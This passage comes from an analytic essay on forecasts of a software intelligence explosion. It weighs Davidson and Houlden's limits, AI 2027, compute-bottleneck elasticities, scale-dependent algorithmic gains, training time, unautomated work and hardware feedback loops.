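There is a limit to how much software can get out of a given amount of compute. For example, no software could make a pocket calculator think as well as a top scientist. Davidson and Houlden call this point "effective limits" and estimate that it lies 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) beyond the software that first achieves full automation. They treat each OOM as a year of progress at the recent rate.

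The first 2 to 6 OOMs would make AI learn as efficiently as humans. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, then 30 years of learning, or about 10⁹ seconds, takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Davidson and Houlden assume for illustration that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 4 OOMs more. The range of 2 to 6 OOMs allows for uncertainty about both numbers.

The other 4 to 10 OOMs come from ways AI could learn more efficiently than people. Much of what people learn is irrelevant to AI research, and skipping it might improve efficiency by a factor of 3 to 10. Better teaching material might give a factor of 3 to 300. The brain also has to send slow signals across distances, and escaping such constraints might give a factor of 3 to 100. A better basic learning algorithm might give a factor of 3 to 30, and AI copies that share their internal states instead of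 talking might give 3 to 10. The full list comes to between 4 and 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and they might have counted some gains twice.

This part is largely guesswork. One critic asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth at most a factor of 30, when nothing in the argument rules out 300 or 3 million. Davidson conceded that the true uncertainty is much wider than his range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess, and he thinks their guesses are still somewhat informative.

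His other defence is that 10 OOMs would be a huge gain by past standards. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by about 2 OOMs in three years, and Epoch AI found no examples of much larger gains. But that is progress in matching an old model with less compute, while the limits are on training a better model with the same compute. Davidson agreed that this difference weakens the comparison.

He also reran the simulation with up to 16 OOMs of improvement beyond human learning instead of 10. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of ten years rose by about ten percentage points, so the assumed limit matters mainly for extreme explosions. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress won't be 30 times faster over a full year without a major change of paradigm. This follows directly from their inputs, because none of their runs allows more than 16 years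 of progress.

### Faster and slower forecasts

*AI 2027* forecasts a faster explosion. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would take to make each advance without help from AI, then how much AI would speed them up. With a fixed supply of hardware, they think people would need about 4 years to get from an AI that matches the best coders to one that matches the best AI researchers. Getting to a vastly better AI researcher would take them another 19 years, and superintelligence in every field another 95. They expect AI to speed up the research fivefold at the start and 2,000-fold by the end, so their median for the whole path is about one year.

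The uncertainty is enormous. The 80% range for the last step, without AI's help, is 2.4 years to a million years.

*AI 2027* forecasts ten years of progress in 13 months, by Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion. They give about a 20% chance to an even faster explosion. The two forecasts share some evidence, so the overlap between their predictions is only weak evidence that either is right. Davidson and Houlden use *AI 2027*'s estimates of the initial speed-up, and Kokotajlo and Lifland use Forethought's five interviews.

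The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) predicts a slower takeoff than the group's earlier *AI 2027*. It lets compute grow and focuses on research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. With Lifland's inputs, it gives a 26% chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year. Lifland raises this to 30%, mainly because AI could also speed up chip production and the wider economy, and could shift to research that needs less compute. The *AI 2027* median of about one year implied roughly even odds for a similar stretch of progress.

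Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are much more sceptical. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that a shortage of compute for experiments would probably stop a software explosion before software became even ten times more efficient, which is less than one year of progress by Davidson and Houlden's measure. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so they use 0.7 as an example, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson and Houlden's model sets the elasticity between research labour and experiment compute at 1, so more labour can always make up for fixed compute.

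Epoch AI has since published a view closer to Davidson and Houlden's. In July 2026, *The missing half of AI futurism debates* called it "quite plausible" that AI would improve very quickly after full automation, because the bottlenecks do not clearly seem strong enough to prevent it.

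## Could a fixed stock of chips or unautomated work stop it?

Erdil and Barnett's objection depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute, which Davidson and Houlden set to 1. Progress could also stall because better algorithms need more chips to be useful, because training takes months, or because people still have to do part of the work.

### Experiments

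The formula that Davidson used in 2023 to combine tasks can also combine labour and compute, and it shows how much depends on the elasticity:

R = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research input, L is cognitive labour and C is experiment compute, all set to 1 today. The elasticity of substitution between L and C is 1/(1 − ρ). Suppose L grows 900-fold, as in the simulation, while C stays at 1. If ρ is −0.5, L^ρ is 1/30 and C^ρ is 1. Their average is about 0.52, and raising that to the power −2 gives an R of 3.7. With infinite labour, R would still reach only 4.

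| Elasticity | ρ | Research input with 900 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | none |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2 |

A ceiling on research input also prevents lasting acceleration. Once input is close to the ceiling, it can't grow enough to offset ideas getting harder to find, so each doubling of software takes longer than the last. Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that an explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one easier. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could have set one off without AI.

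Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that period. If a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute leads companies to use 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimate 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

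They then replace compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run. FLOPs became cheaper, but these experiments grew so much that the price of each one rose faster than researchers' pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't do without it. The estimated elasticity is now −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With an elasticity of zero, extra researchers add nothing without more experiments. Better algorithms don't help either, because they make experiments and frontier training runs cheaper by the same factor.

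The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant over time, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. An error in the ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over time, and there is little reason to think it stayed constant. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

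Davidson had answered Erdil and Barnett a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, but they come from settings such as manufacturing, where the ratio of labour to capital varied perhaps twofold. An explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, possibly because firms reorganise production around whatever input is plentiful, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research within weeks. The estimates also cover increases in the number of workers, whereas AI researchers would be smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

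Davidson also thinks the implied ceilings on the speed-up are too low. At Erdil and Barnett's example elasticity of 0.7, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up today's software progress only about sixfold. He considers a ceiling below tenfold implausible and has some doubts about one below thirtyfold, because such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every step. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. His estimate is an intuition informed by conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could accept a low ceiling instead.

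His reply to the argument about frontier experiments is better supported. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, but algorithms kept improving. This is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against one of 0.7 or 0.8, because the number of researchers was also growing quickly.

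Davidson argues that within his range, compute makes little difference until labour has grown by about 5 OOMs. But in the table, with labour up only 900 times (about 3 OOMs), moving from the top of his range to the bottom cuts research input from 30 to 10. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by at least 5 OOMs in under a year despite the bottleneck.

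### Gains that need scale

The second obstacle concerns the measurements. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find which inventions were responsible. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to transformers, reduced it by less than a factor of 10.

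The transformer's advantage over LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, grew with the size of the training run. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to a run of about 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives a factor of 352. A correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data, which also matters more in large runs, contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes about 2.6.

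The product is about 3,360. In logarithmic terms, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it. They would still account for about 72% of the full 22,000 if none of the unexplained remainder depended on scale. But the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out better data and everything since 2023.

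If the result holds, the switch to transformers is worth a factor of 8 in one run and 352 in another, which a single number for software can't capture. The factor also rises as runs grow, even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever-larger models of the same design, a transformer that activates only part of its network for each word. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

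Estimates of r could be too high if they include gains from putting old ideas on more chips, because those gains would stop once the chips were fixed. Davidson and Houlden lower their estimate from 3 to 1.7 for fixed hardware, which is meant to cover a similar effect, but the reduction may not be large enough.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual formula is wrong and give an extreme alternative, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 10 to 100 adds no capability until more chips arrive. However, they suggest that researchers found methods suited to large scale because the scale was growing. An AI told to improve itself on fixed chips would look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university labs already do. This is reasonable to expect, but nobody has tested whether such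 a search would sustain the recent pace of improvement.

One figure that supports the optimists comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so small training runs have clearly kept benefiting from better algorithms. The difference from Gundlach and colleagues' results may be partly due to better data, which they did not test. Recent estimates of total software progress range from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, and they are hard to improve because there is little information about how much compute companies have used to train models since 2024.

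### Training time

Frontier training runs can take three months or more. If every improvement required training a new model, there could be only a few generations of models a year, however fast the AIs thought.

Forethought answers that more efficient training can also be faster. When an algorithm halves the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, a developer can train a better model in the same three months or an equally good one in six weeks. Shortening a three-month run to one week takes a 13-fold gain in training efficiency, or 3.7 doublings. That is about two and a half years of progress at the recent rate, or three months at ten times that rate, and using it all for speed would leave the model no more capable than before.

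Davidson and Houlden's simulation with retraining suggests that this drawback is substantial but manageable. Developers can also keep improving an existing model after its main training run. Chan and colleagues consider both workarounds plausible but found no direct evidence of how much they could help.

Some delays don't shrink as efficiency improves, because certain problems have to be solved in order and chips can only run so fast. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects to forecasts based on past growth rates for a related reason. Those rates come from ordinary-sized research communities and may not apply to a workforce of millions, which can't divide every problem into millions of parts.

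### Work that only people can do

Until full automation, the remaining human tasks can greatly limit progress. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do half of the tasks, it can raise research capacity only about 6-fold, even if it is infinitely efficient. The limit rises to about 370-fold when AI can do 90% of the tasks, and to above 100,000-fold at 99%. A few unautomated tasks would therefore still allow a large speed-up, but not an unlimited one.

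The same problem can arise among the algorithms themselves. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that runs two algorithms, each using half the compute. If AI can improve only one of them, perfecting it at best halves the total compute needed, so progress speeds up and then stalls. AI is probably most useful for algorithms that are easy to check, such as those that reduce the compute needed to run a model. It is less useful for designing new architectures, where checking an idea takes a lot of compute.

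In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model automation across the whole economy. In their model, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output funds more research. They find that unautomated tasks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, because the share of tasks left to humans shrinks before it can hold back the rest. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years.

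This result doesn't show that software could do it alone, since hardware and the economy also grow in the simulation. The result also depends on the speed of automation. Chan and colleagues point out that no one has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

### How far has automation got?

Automation inside AI companies has moved quickly in 2026. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. METR reported in November that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks.

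These measures are weak evidence about the work that is left. METR's 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, and a 50% success rate is too low for much unsupervised research. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study in which AI agents worked on speeding up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

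Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Anton Korinek of Anthropic and the University of Virginia. Korinek also co-wrote the paper on innovation networks. They know the work well, and their employers have a stake in how people see it.

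The judgement rests on a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, whose authors work at METR, Epoch AI and universities. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiplies three numbers:

- how much software improves for each 1% of extra research effort, which they put at 1%;
- how many points of capability come with better software, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency;
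- how much research effort rises with each extra point of capability, which nobody has measured well.

For progress to sustain its own acceleration, the product must exceed 1, so the third number must be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Its engineers reported that an intermediate model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required roughly a ninefold gain.

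Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and engineers' productivity is only one part of research effort, so the true average may be well below 9%. But the recent rate could be higher than the average. If the whole gain had come from the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, above the 15% threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than software, returns are below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

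### What fixing the chips leaves out

The stock of chips is not fixed. World AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, which allows more experiments and larger training runs. When r is below 1, steady growth in chips can keep software improving at a steady rate, but progress would accelerate only if AI also sped up the growth of computing capacity.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three ways AI could improve AI in a feedback loop: by writing better software, designing better chips or helping to build more chips. Forethought accordingly distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion. The first is driven by software alone, the second adds chip technology, and the third also adds chip production.

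Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain accelerating growth alone can sustain it together. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software makes software improve 0.8% faster and hardware 0.3% faster, and that a 1% improvement in hardware makes hardware improve 0.8% faster and software 0.3% faster. Neither can sustain acceleration alone, because a 1% improvement would have to speed up further improvement by more than 1%. If both get 1% better, however, each improves 1.1% faster, and growth accelerates. The general condition in Davidson and colleagues' model extends this calculation to any number of fields and adds the loop through the economy, in which AI's earnings pay for more chips and research.

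The hardware loops would relieve the shortage of experiment compute and supply the scale that some algorithms need. But they would take much longer to start, because new chips and data centres usually take years to build. They are also easier for other people to block. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.
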